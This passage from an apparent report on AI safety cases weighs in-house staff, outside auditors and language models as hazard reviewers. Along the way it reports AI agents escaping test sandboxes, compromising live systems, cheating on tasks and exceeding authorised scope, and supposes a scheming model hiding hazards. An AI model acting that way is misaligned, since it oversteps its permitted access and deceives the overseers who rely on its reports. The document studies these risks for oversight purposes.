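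Buhl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the people who review a safety case. An ethics board may be more independent than an internal safety team, but its members usually have less time and less practical experience with the models. Developers also learn about their models earlier than anyone else, and some of what their staff know is hard to put into words.

They advise giving different parts of the company the jobs of writing the safety case, reviewing it and trying to break it. They suggest using the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. In a typical version, the people who build a product manage its risks, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors report to the board on whether both groups are doing their jobs.

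Under this arrangement, the team running the cyber tests in June wouldn't have made the final decision on whether to continue. A risk team could have asked why isolated agents were talking to each other, and an auditor could have checked whether anyone had followed up the observation from May. But separate lines protect less well against an assumption shared across the company than against one manager's wishes. All of these people would still have had the same employer, and they might also have shared the belief that the sandbox would hold.

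### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack, and in August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's added urgency to the attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", and its new safeguards added about 20% to the computing needed for some of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

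On 20 September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. ITHome reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

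This is good evidence that in-house testing can stop a release. Employees found a fault in a valuable product, told their leadership, and the company gave up its launch date. At Boeing, by contrast, the test pilot's alarming result didn't change the design.

The decision is weaker evidence that employees can find hazards nobody has thought of. After July, everyone at OpenAI knew that an agent might go beyond its instructions, so its testers knew what to look for. The company also had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because the press was watching and its main safety document was under revision. A similar decision in a quiet year, about a hazard that had never made the news, would be stronger evidence of how well the company shelters its reviewers from pressure.

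Outsiders also see a biased sample of these decisions. The public usually finds out when leadership accepts a warning and cancels a launch, but may never learn that leadership rejected a recommendation if nothing goes wrong afterward. To judge how much influence the Safety Advisory Group has, a reviewer would need to know how many of its recommendations leadership rejected, and why.

### What in-house staff can vouch for

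Employees are well placed to identify hazards that arise from how a model works, such as a shared store that lets agents communicate. They can also test for known hazards and stop a dangerous run. A reviewer should generally give more weight to their warnings than to their reassurances, because the company loses money when it acts on a warning. For example, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

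OpenAI's staff can't settle alone whether a model has crossed a threshold that would force the company to stop work. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack, people from two advocacy groups said the research model seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about this, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). It stopped training and using the model on 25 July, which was cautious, but outsiders still couldn't tell how it had applied its own definition of Critical.

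The same is true of a company's assurance that its safeguards work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Yet METR had noted in July that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Anthropic may have fixed the problem or may have meant something narrower by misbehaviour, but an outsider would need to see the tests to know.

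In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the public is right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how this has worked out in other industries. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more demand for audits. But the Boeing and Nimrod cases support their argument, as does the difference between OpenAI's and METR's explanations of the same attack.

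Employees also can't vouch for their own freedom to speak, because someone who feels pressure to call a model safe may also feel pressure to deny being pressured. An outside interviewer who promises confidentiality has a better chance of getting an honest answer.

Most importantly, employees can't establish on their own that the hazard list is complete. A second in-house team may have learned from the same incidents and trust the same sandbox, so its agreement adds less than it seems to. A developer could more credibly claim that named teams had searched for particular kinds of hazard in a particular version of the model. It could attach every warning its staff raised, the company's response to each, and any recommendation its leadership rejected. For the July tests, that record would have included the message board an internal team saw in May.

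## Can outside reviewers supply the missing independence and competence?

A developer's staff can't establish alone that their hazard list is complete, so the developer may ask outsiders to review it. Some outsiders work for governments, whose secrecy rules limit what they can report. Others come from research groups, universities and private companies, and usually play a supporting role. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a typical assessment, in which internal teams examine a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the results, bring independent methods or add expertise. But someone has usually decided which hazards to look for before either stage begins.

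### Six reviewers and one safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't want. According to the safety case, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The company's tests suggested that the model didn't have both abilities.

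*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped to create the role of independent safety auditor in British defence. He also co-developed the review method, so the paper's favourable assessment of it isn't entirely disinterested.

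Barrett and colleagues recommend that the most experienced person lead the team and choose the other members to suit the claims in the safety case. For instance, a case that relies on test results needs somebody who has built and run such tests. New teams should also practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, so they can compare their findings with that team's.

Each reviewer first read Google DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts. This was meant to prevent groupthink, since a reviewer who hears a colleague criticise one test may stop looking at the others. Together, these early notes contained many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance found more of them.

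That is unusually direct evidence that competence helps people find gaps, but it comes from only six people, and the paper gives no individual counts.

At the end, the team went back to the early notes and found a few significant points that nobody had developed. One was that the case covers whether the model can scheme but not how likely it is to try. At the warfarin clinic, a similar "parked" issue never reached the final list because nobody went back to look for it.

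### What the reviewers found

The most important objection is that severe harm may not require great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Nobody had to hide anything, because the update passed the ordinary checks. An AI model with permission to make such changes might cause severe harm without being especially stealthy.

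The reviewers' other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error, but that is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both examples were also accidents, so they show how much damage a single change can do but not how easily somebody could cause it on purpose.

Barrett and colleagues also examined how Google DeepMind had identified hazards. The safety case describes three threats, in which the model sabotages code, research or decisions. They call these threats a useful starting point, but found no hazard log with causes and severity ratings, no sign of a recognised method, and no argument that the three threats were the only ones that mattered.

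The reviewers therefore brainstormed their own ways that a model used inside the company could cause severe harm. In one, staff gradually rely too much on AI, their safety checks weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness. In another, a model that isn't scheming makes an ordinary mistake in an important system. The case's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", seems to cover such mistakes, though Google DeepMind might reply that they were outside the case's scope.

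### What they could not check

The reviewers had very little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the team worked mainly from published documents, which left several basic questions open:

- whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards
- whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
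- what Google DeepMind counted as severe harm
- whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research

Google DeepMind may have had a full hazard log that it didn't publish. The reviewers had to make assumptions, so they may have criticised a system that differs from the real one. They also judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which would be too strict for a research exercise.

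This team resembles Northern Doors, whose outside engineers were skilled and independent but had never worked on a platform. The reviewers could find faults in the argument but not a hazard that depended on how Google's systems fit together.

Outside reviewers can do better when they have inside access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

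### Three designs for outside review

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to make outside review more regular. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check a developer's safety claims and its practices as a whole, including how it makes decisions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the developer continuously. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes licensed bodies that verify whether an AI system meets set requirements in a particular use.

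| | Auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Embedded assessment (Charnock and colleagues) | Verification organisations (Kalkar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the developer for now, but never according to the result. The industry should move to other models | No significant commercial ties, and no payment that depends on the result | Developers pay into a compulsory shared fund |
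| Who selects | Standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor | Developer and evaluator reach an agreement | The fund's administrator |
| Equity | The lead auditor may hold no direct shares in the developer. Others must disclose theirs | Evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts | Nobody who holds direct shares, or whose immediate family does, may take part |
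| Cooling-off period | Yes, for moves in both directions | Suggested before an evaluator joins the developer or a competitor | No specific rule |
| Access | Depends on the level of assurance, and can include model internals, records and interviews | The same as employees who do similar work | The evaluator proposes it, an oversight body checks it, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
| Publication | The board gets the full report and the public gets a summary | A detailed public report at least every quarter | The company and oversight body get the full report, and the public gets a structured statement |

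The differences over equity would affect who could take part in an audit. Suppose the evaluator with $2 million of shares leaves her company and keeps them. Under the auditing proposal, she could help to audit her former employer after a cooling-off period if she disclosed the shares and didn't lead the audit. Under the rule for verification organisations, she couldn't take part at all. She might not be able to sell the shares, because many frontier developers are private and former employees can't always sell at short notice.

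Embedded assessment gives evaluators the best chance of finding hazards that depend on internal systems. Charnock and colleagues compare it with the inspection of American nuclear plants, where at least two resident inspectors work at each site. But those inspectors work for the government, whereas an AI evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company under inspection. An evaluator who spends months beside the same engineers may also come to share their assumptions. Colleagues who don't work at the developer could reduce this risk by periodically reviewing the findings.

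Verification organisations would be the most financially independent of the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. A legislature would have to create the fund and make companies pay. American drug regulation is a precedent, since manufacturers pay fees towards the government's review of their products but don't choose the reviewers.

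### Why it matters who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators could develop the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate their securities. If one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could take the securities to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient.

Shopping around for an evaluator can mislead people even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious hazard, and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing it. If an administrator assigns one evaluator, the chance of a clean report is 20%. If the developer can consult all three privately and publish only the best result, the chance of a clean report rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent.

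A developer could get a clean report without bribing or threatening anyone. A reviewer who sees only that report can't tell how the developer got it, so they should ask whether the developer had approached any other evaluators. A public record of every engagement, opened before the work starts, would be a more reliable way to find out.

An outside administrator could also choose badly, for example by favouring a cheap evaluator, or one that knows a lot about cyberattacks but nothing about biology. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose comparing prices only among bidders with the necessary skills, and letting a company object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification.

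### The same few people

The main objection to all three designs is that few people are competent to do the work, and many of those who are have ties to the developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers, who often share friends, professional networks and views about which risks matter.

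Outside evaluators may share the developers' blind spots, which is a problem for team composition as well as independence. A one-year cooling-off period would do little about this, because the evaluators would still have the same training afterwards.

If everyone with a connection is excluded, the remaining reviewers might be independent but unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees as subcontractors for narrow technical jobs, under a lead auditor without such ties. This is like pairing an in-house railway expert with a neutral leader. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead could become a mere "front" for someone else's work, but they think requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help.

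A milder remedy is to disclose conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends AEF-1, a standard for frontier AI evaluations, as a basis for contracts between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, payment also shouldn't depend on the result, and evaluators should be free to choose their own methods instead of just confirming the developer's.

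Readers can learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how much it changed the report. If they read that an evaluator earns 40% of its income from one developer, they still don't know whether to ignore a favourable finding or just trust it less. Financial auditors often limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of the firm's total. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and ten to stay at 10%. There are barely enough such developers, so Brundage and colleagues suspect that the limit may need to be higher for AI. An evaluator could also take on other kinds of work, but selling advice to the companies it assesses would create a new conflict.

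Even an unpaid evaluator may depend on a developer for access. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took care to be constructive because they worried that criticism could discourage developers from publishing such cases. Their concern was reasonable, but it also put mild pressure on them. Investigations can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research's AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, which few small research groups could easily afford.

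The three proposals try to make access depend less on the developer's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues would settle access rights before the work begins and require the developer to give a specific reason for refusing any later request. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would give an arbitrator the final decision and let an evaluator report that there wasn't enough evidence to judge. A company would then gain little by hiding a document, because the public statement would list what the evaluator couldn't assess.

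None of this makes the pool of evaluators larger. Kalkar and colleagues propose to enlarge it with training, certificates and regular tests of evaluators' skill. They borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, which sometimes slip test samples into ordinary casework so that analysts don't know when they are being tested. A certifying body could test hazard identification in a similar way by taking an old hazard list, deleting several entries that later incidents proved important, and counting how many the evaluator restores. This would measure the relevant skill more directly than a doctorate or a list of past projects, although an evaluator might already have read about the incidents.

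### When the tests themselves go wrong

Charnock and colleagues describe how models from two developers besides OpenAI escaped from tests in 2026. A configuration error gave the machines in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests live internet access, and models that should have been isolated compromised the live systems of three organisations. At Meta, a misconfigured sandbox let an internal model reach the internet.

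These accounts name the company whose model escaped, but they don't establish who configured the machines. A developer's own engineers or a contractor could have done it. If reviewers knew who did, they could tell whose competence to question and whether other developers might have the same fault.

A contractor that builds cyber tests for three developers would have some advantages over their in-house teams. It would see more models, and could recognise a problem in one company's logs that it had already met at another. It would also not depend on a single developer for all its income.

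But if the contractor uses the same template for all three, one wrong setting could expose all three sets of tests. The developers might also be reassured by one another's results, although three companies using the same contractor's sandbox without an incident is closer to one piece of evidence than three. The contractor would also have a reason to play down a fault, because it could lose the other two clients by admitting the fault to one.

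A developer could reduce these problems by asking a different firm to check the contractor's test environment, much as railways keep designers and assessors apart. The contract should also require the contractor to tell all its clients about a fault. The contractor could do this without naming the developer that found the fault first.

Outside testing can therefore add hazards as well as find them. A hazard list for a frontier model should cover hazards from testing, whoever runs the tests, with entries such as "the test machine can reach the internet". A team that studies only the finished product would miss these hazards, just as a team studying a train door might forget that engineers have to test it on a live railway.

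### What the rules require

Several laws and promises now call for outside review, but most are recent and they ask for different things:

| Rule or promise | What it asks for | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified external evaluators test models, with some exceptions | Applies to developers that choose to sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual independent audit of large frontier developers | Became law in July 2026, and audits start in 2028 |
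| California SB 813 | The state approves verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods | Passed in September 2026, with approvals due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state | Passed in September 2026, with registration due by 2029 |
| White House accord | Developers promise internal controls and outside auditing | Signed in September 2026, and voluntary |
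| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Independent evaluators receive access like that of employees | Announced in September 2026 |

The Illinois law is the only one of these that will require developers to hire an outsider. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But they check whether a developer complies with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. This is closer to the work of a defence contractor's own auditor than to that of an independent safety assessor. If a developer leaves a hazard out of its framework and then fully follows it, the auditor may have nothing to report.

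The law requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks". A developer could satisfy this requirement by asking outsiders either to search for new hazards or to test for a known one.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate evaluators instead of developers. SB 813 doesn't require developers to use an approved organisation, so approval mainly helps those that already want a credible review. It could still spare a safety case reviewer from having to check the evaluator's competence personally. Registration under AB 1405 would at least show who is doing the evaluations.

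The White House accord leaves enforcement to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues object that it endorses self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and that this could make independent verification less valuable.

The EU Code's rule on external evaluators covers testing but not risk identification. This division is common. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, separate risk identification from risk analysis and put the gathering of external information under analysis. Outsiders who join at the analysis stage can show that a listed hazard is worse than the developer thought, but they may never look for hazards missing from the list.

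Verification organisations would have the same limitation, since Kalkar and colleagues want them to check systems against requirements set by other bodies. They could do some exploratory work, which they would report separately. Brundage and colleagues give auditors more freedom to change an audit's scope when something unexpected appears, and want to keep some loosely structured testing because it can reveal new kinds of failure.

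### Whether the pledges will reach new hazards

The pledges to embed outside evaluators in AI companies could go furthest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside reviewers ongoing access, with desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support, which commits them to very little.

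Both embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe took place before these pledges, so they don't show how the companies will keep their promises. Anthropic has since announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a large consultancy. Accenture is unlikely to get much of its income from one client, so it should easily meet a limit on financial dependence. But it also sells advice, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar an evaluator from selling advice to the companies it evaluates. They also report tensions over what the evaluators may publish, and they criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague.

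The scope of the work is just as important. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators begin with how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models pursue the intended goals. These priorities are sensible after the events of 2026, but a team chosen for them would probably consist of security and machine-learning specialists, who might not notice a biological hazard or a harm that builds up across many users. Charnock and colleagues hope later assessments will cover more areas and find more "unknown unknowns", and expect that several organisations may need to work together to supply the expertise.

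A developer could explicitly include a search for new hazards in its agreement with outside reviewers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and then compare their analysis with the developer's. Embedded evaluators could spend their first week learning how the systems work, interviewing staff and listing hazards, without seeing the developer's list. If they then published the number of hazards on each list, the overlap, and what the developer did about each new entry, readers could see whether the evaluators had added anything.

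## Can AI systems take a seat on the hazard identification team?

Competent outside reviewers are scarce, but a company can run a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) cheaply at any hour. Researchers have been trying these models on hazard analysis since at least 2023. How much a model helps depends partly on what the team asks it to do and when.

### Drafting, filling in and challenging

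The simplest way to use an AI system is to ask it for a draft. Eastern Doors could describe its train door, have a model list twenty hazards, and tell its engineers to correct the list. According to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), most teams that use AI for safety analysis work in this order.

A second use for a model is to fill in a fixed worksheet. Software creates an empty row for each question, such as the four that Mylius asked about every control action in his STPA. The model must write a hazard in each row or explain why there isn't one. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that the analysis of a small system with 20 control actions could have to cover 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios for how they lead to a loss. People tire of this work and skip rows. A model could draft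 in minutes all the rows missing from the HAZOP standard's train protection worksheet.

The third use is to challenge a list that people have already written. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 participants, including graduate students and researchers, drew their own picture of an AI product's risks before seeing any of the tool's suggestions.

### The competence shadow

Siddique argues that the order matters because a plausible draft narrows what its readers think of, an effect he calls the competence shadow. He divides a safety engineer's competence into knowledge of the domain, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of the setting, and judgement. He thinks language models are good with standards and documents but weak on the last three. A model's draft for the train door might therefore cover sensor faults thoroughly but leave out how crowds board, and engineers who read it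 would start by thinking about sensors.

He describes four effects on a person who reviews an AI draft. Each has a number for how much of the reviewer's ability to find missing hazards survives it:

| Effect | What happens | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | The reviewer spends 70% of their effort checking the draft | 0.3 |
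| Confidence | The reviewer drops some of their own ideas because the AI didn't list them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers cut the schedule by 40% because the draft took minutes | 0.6 |

The effects multiply, so the reviewer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about a tenth, of their usual ability. Call this fraction *a*. Siddique writes q_h for the share of all hazards that a person would find alone, and q_AI for the share that the AI would find. With one reviewer:

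Share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × q_h

Suppose a door has 100 hazards, of which a person working alone would find 85 and an AI would find 65. If the person instead reviewed the AI's list with their full ability, they would find about 30 of the 35 hazards it missed, for a total of 95. With only a tenth of that ability, they would find about three, for a total of 68, and the company would have done better to have the person work without the AI.

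AI help lowers the quality of the result whenever the share found is less than q_h, which happens when:

q_AI < q_h × (1 − a) / (1 − a × q_h)

Siddique gives a threshold of 0.74 in his example, but his formula and numbers give about 0.84. The AI would have to be almost as good as the person before its draft stopped doing harm. With an AI that finds 65 hazards, the reviewer would need to keep about two-thirds of their ability for the draft to do no net harm.

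He compares four ways of working, against a person alone at 85%:

| Way of working | Who does what | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts and one person reviews | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the lists | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People find the hazards, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references to standards | 84% |
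| Human-initiated exploration | One person writes a list, and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

In the last of these, the person misses 15 hazards, of which the AI could find 65%. Siddique assumes that seeing the person's list reduces the AI's ability by 30%, and that the person accepts 70% of its suggestions. That adds 15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about five hazards.

Siddique derived the formulas from his assumptions but didn't measure any of the numbers in them. He calls the values illustrative and asks other researchers to measure them in real safety teams. The closest experiment he cites didn't involve hazard analysis, but it found that the performance of 758 consultants fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

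The comparison between the four ways of working is also less even than it looks. The 88% for independent analysis comes almost entirely from having three people, because the same formula still gives 88% without the AI. The 90% for human-initiated exploration assumes the person has all the time they need. If managers cut that person's time by 40% too, the share falls to about 67%, which is no better than reviewing a draft. With full time in both cases, human-initiated exploration reaches 90% and reviewing a draft reaches 70%. A company that lets its people write first but halves their hours could therefore lose everything it gained from the better order.

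The attention figure may be too pessimistic, since a search usually turns up more in its first hour than in its last. Still, the general idea fits Lihou's warning about leaders who supply the causes themselves.

### Two identical tables

Siddique asks assessors to imagine two identical FMEA tables. In one, engineers thought of the failures themselves and used AI for the formatting. In the other, an AI wrote the list of failures and the engineers accepted it.

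If both tables describe the same door, they omit the same hazards. But the assessor doesn't know whether they omit any, and a thorough search that found nothing more is better evidence than a weak one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the door has one further serious hazard. If the engineers' own search would have found it 90% of the time, the chance that it exists and they missed it is now:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

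If the reviewed draft would have caught it only 68% of the time, the remaining chance is about 7%, three times as high, even though every row is the same.

### From ChatGPT in 2023 to tools that analyse themselves

An early study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used ChatGPT for STPA on an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. It concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to use systems thinking or follow up on their own earlier answers.

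Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better results with GPT-4o on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Reviewers rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. But the prompt also contained hazards from other systems, and 22 of the loss scenarios were about those, including one about a satellite that couldn't collect scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model analyzed the brakes. The brake example also came from a public handbook that the model may have seen in training, and the researchers didn't count the hazards it missed.

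In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. An assessor who skimmed such a worksheet might easily approve it. These models were from GPT-4o's generation, and current ones may do much better.

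Other comparisons with human experts also favour using AI as an assistant. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a workflow in which engineers check the model's work at each stage. On one manufacturing example, the workflow took less expert effort than traditional workshops and gave better results than simply asking a model for hazards, but its results were less complete than the experts' own. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' safety documents with those of experienced engineers and similarly concluded that models should support experts, not replace them.

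A fairer test would also score a second human team against the same expert list. The Ministry of Defence's two contractors each missed hazards that the other found, so a competent human team might also miss hazards on that list.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that has models fill in an STPA worksheet, then ran it on a description of itself. Zafar, Carella and Mata also applied STPA to the use of language models in safety work, and found risks in the tools' behaviour and in how engineers interact with them.

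Tetteh and colleagues drew up 21 principles for the analysis, such as never inventing a safety standard, and eight for running the tool, such as logging every call to a model. They then searched the tool's analysis of itself for phrases that matched each principle:

| Pair of models | Principles for the analysis | Principles for running the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
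| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The models had all these principles in their instructions, so the result is less impressive than it first appears. But they weren't simply copying. Analyses of ordinary hardware under the same instructions matched almost none of the eight, and the weaker pair once matched six without any principles in its instructions.

The measurements are also rough. When another model judged whether the analyses contained each principle, it agreed only moderately with the phrase search (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers report that fuller instructions seemed to produce better coverage in an earlier experiment, but not when they repeated it. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses, so the study can't show whether the tool finds the hazards an expert would.

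The choice of model made a large difference. Given the same instructions and three ordinary systems, the tersest of five models wrote an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and the most thorough wrote 183. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but for a company, picking a model without testing it is a bit like appointing a study leader without asking about their experience.

### What a reviewer without a career can offer

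A model has no salary or next contract to lose. If the model at Eastern Doors lists "object too thin for the sensor to detect", the platform supervisor only has to confirm that passengers carry thin dog leads. That is easier than being the first to raise an expensive problem in front of the project director.

Models can also draw on knowledge from many fields. In the study of the coding agent, a model that received the notes from every session might connect the hostile web page with the laboratory order, even if the security specialist and the biologist never met. Models can read far more than people have time for, as AI agents did for METR's investigators after the Hugging Face attack.

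*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gives a reason for caution about making up the whole team from models, with one as the biologist, one as the chemist, and so on. Teams of language models underperformed by 6% to 41%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert, because they compromised instead of relying on the expert's knowledge. Larger teams did worse. A company could instead ask each model separately and keep every list, so that good ideas aren't lost through compromise.

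### Whose model, and whose training data?

The people who run a model have careers that its findings could affect. If the model comes from the developer under review, the developer's staff trained it, write its instructions and decide which of its answers to keep. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of missing a certain hazard on each run, and the runs are independent. A developer that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one list without the hazard (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Choosing that list would be a new form of an old problem, shopping for a lenient evaluator. The cheapest worksheet in the study by Lee and colleagues cost about one cent, so ten runs at that price would cost about ten cents.

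An assessor could reasonably treat such a model's reassurances with the same caution as those of the developer's employees.

Shared training data causes a different problem. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) projects that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 60% would together find 92%, because both would miss only 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. This holds if their errors are unrelated. If the AI finds only hazards the person also finds, the total stays at 80%.

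Two models may well make the same errors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five models on sensor readings. They were nearly perfect when a single sensor passed its safety limit. But in 20 scenarios where several sensors were high at once, each still just under its limit, all five rarely or never gave a warning. Domain experts hadn't yet validated some of the expected answers, so this isn't conclusive. If those answers are right, though, a company that used one of these models to check another would have been wrongly reassured.

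The risk is greater when the system under review is itself a language model. If both models learned from similar text to treat a certain kind of instruction as harmless, the system will follow it and the reviewer will not flag it. The strong pair in the study by Tetteh and colleagues both came from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models with less in common.

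A model that reviews its own successor may have a further conflict of interest if it wrote code or training examples for the successor, much like an engineer who assesses their own design. It may also fail to recognise dangers that depend on abilities it lacks. If the older model were scheming, it might deliberately leave out a hazard, and greater competence would then make it a worse reviewer. One advantage is that people have had longer to find the older model's faults. The most useful AI opinion for an assessor would come from another developer's model that the assessor runs personally, after people have written their own list of hazards.

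### What the record should contain

The use of language models on safety-critical systems "must be thoroughly reported", according to *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024). Siddique suggests that assessors ask which way of working the team used for each task, whether the AI was good enough for it, and where each hazard came from. To answer these questions, and those about independence, an assessor would need roughly the following:

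| What the company records | What the assessor can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The people's own list, saved before they saw any AI output | What the team could find without help |
| Who or what first suggested each hazard | How much of the list is an edited AI draft |
| Every suggestion the team rejected, with the reason | Whether people dismissed good ideas, their own or the AI's |
| The hours people spent, and the hours allowed before the company used AI | Whether managers cut the time for thinking |
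| The model, its version and settings, its instructions and the system description | Whether the model had an accurate picture, and whether somebody else can repeat the work |
| Every run, including those the team discarded | Whether the team picked a convenient answer |
| Who built the model, and its connection to the system under review | How much its agreement is worth |

Software can collect some of this automatically. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues records the model, its settings and each call to it. By default, it stores only a digital fingerprint of each prompt and answer, which protects confidential designs. An assessor can use a fingerprint to check that nobody has altered a text, but can't recover the text from it, so the company should also keep the full prompts and answers.

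It is hardest to judge whether the AI was good enough, because nobody has a complete list of hazards from which to calculate q_AI. The assessor could give the model the same test as a human evaluator, by deleting entries from an old hazard list and asking the model to restore them. The list should come from a system whose accidents were never published, because the model may have read about published accidents in training.

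If Eastern Doors can produce only the finished table, the assessor should assume that an AI drafted it and people edited it.

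## How much does evidence of competence add to a claim that the hazard list is complete?

Suppose the company with the coding agent chose its panel carefully, had people write their own lists before they consulted an AI, and kept a full record. Its safety case could then argue like this:

1. The team was competent to identify the hazards of this agent.
2. It had the information and time it needed.
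3. Its members were free to report whatever they found.
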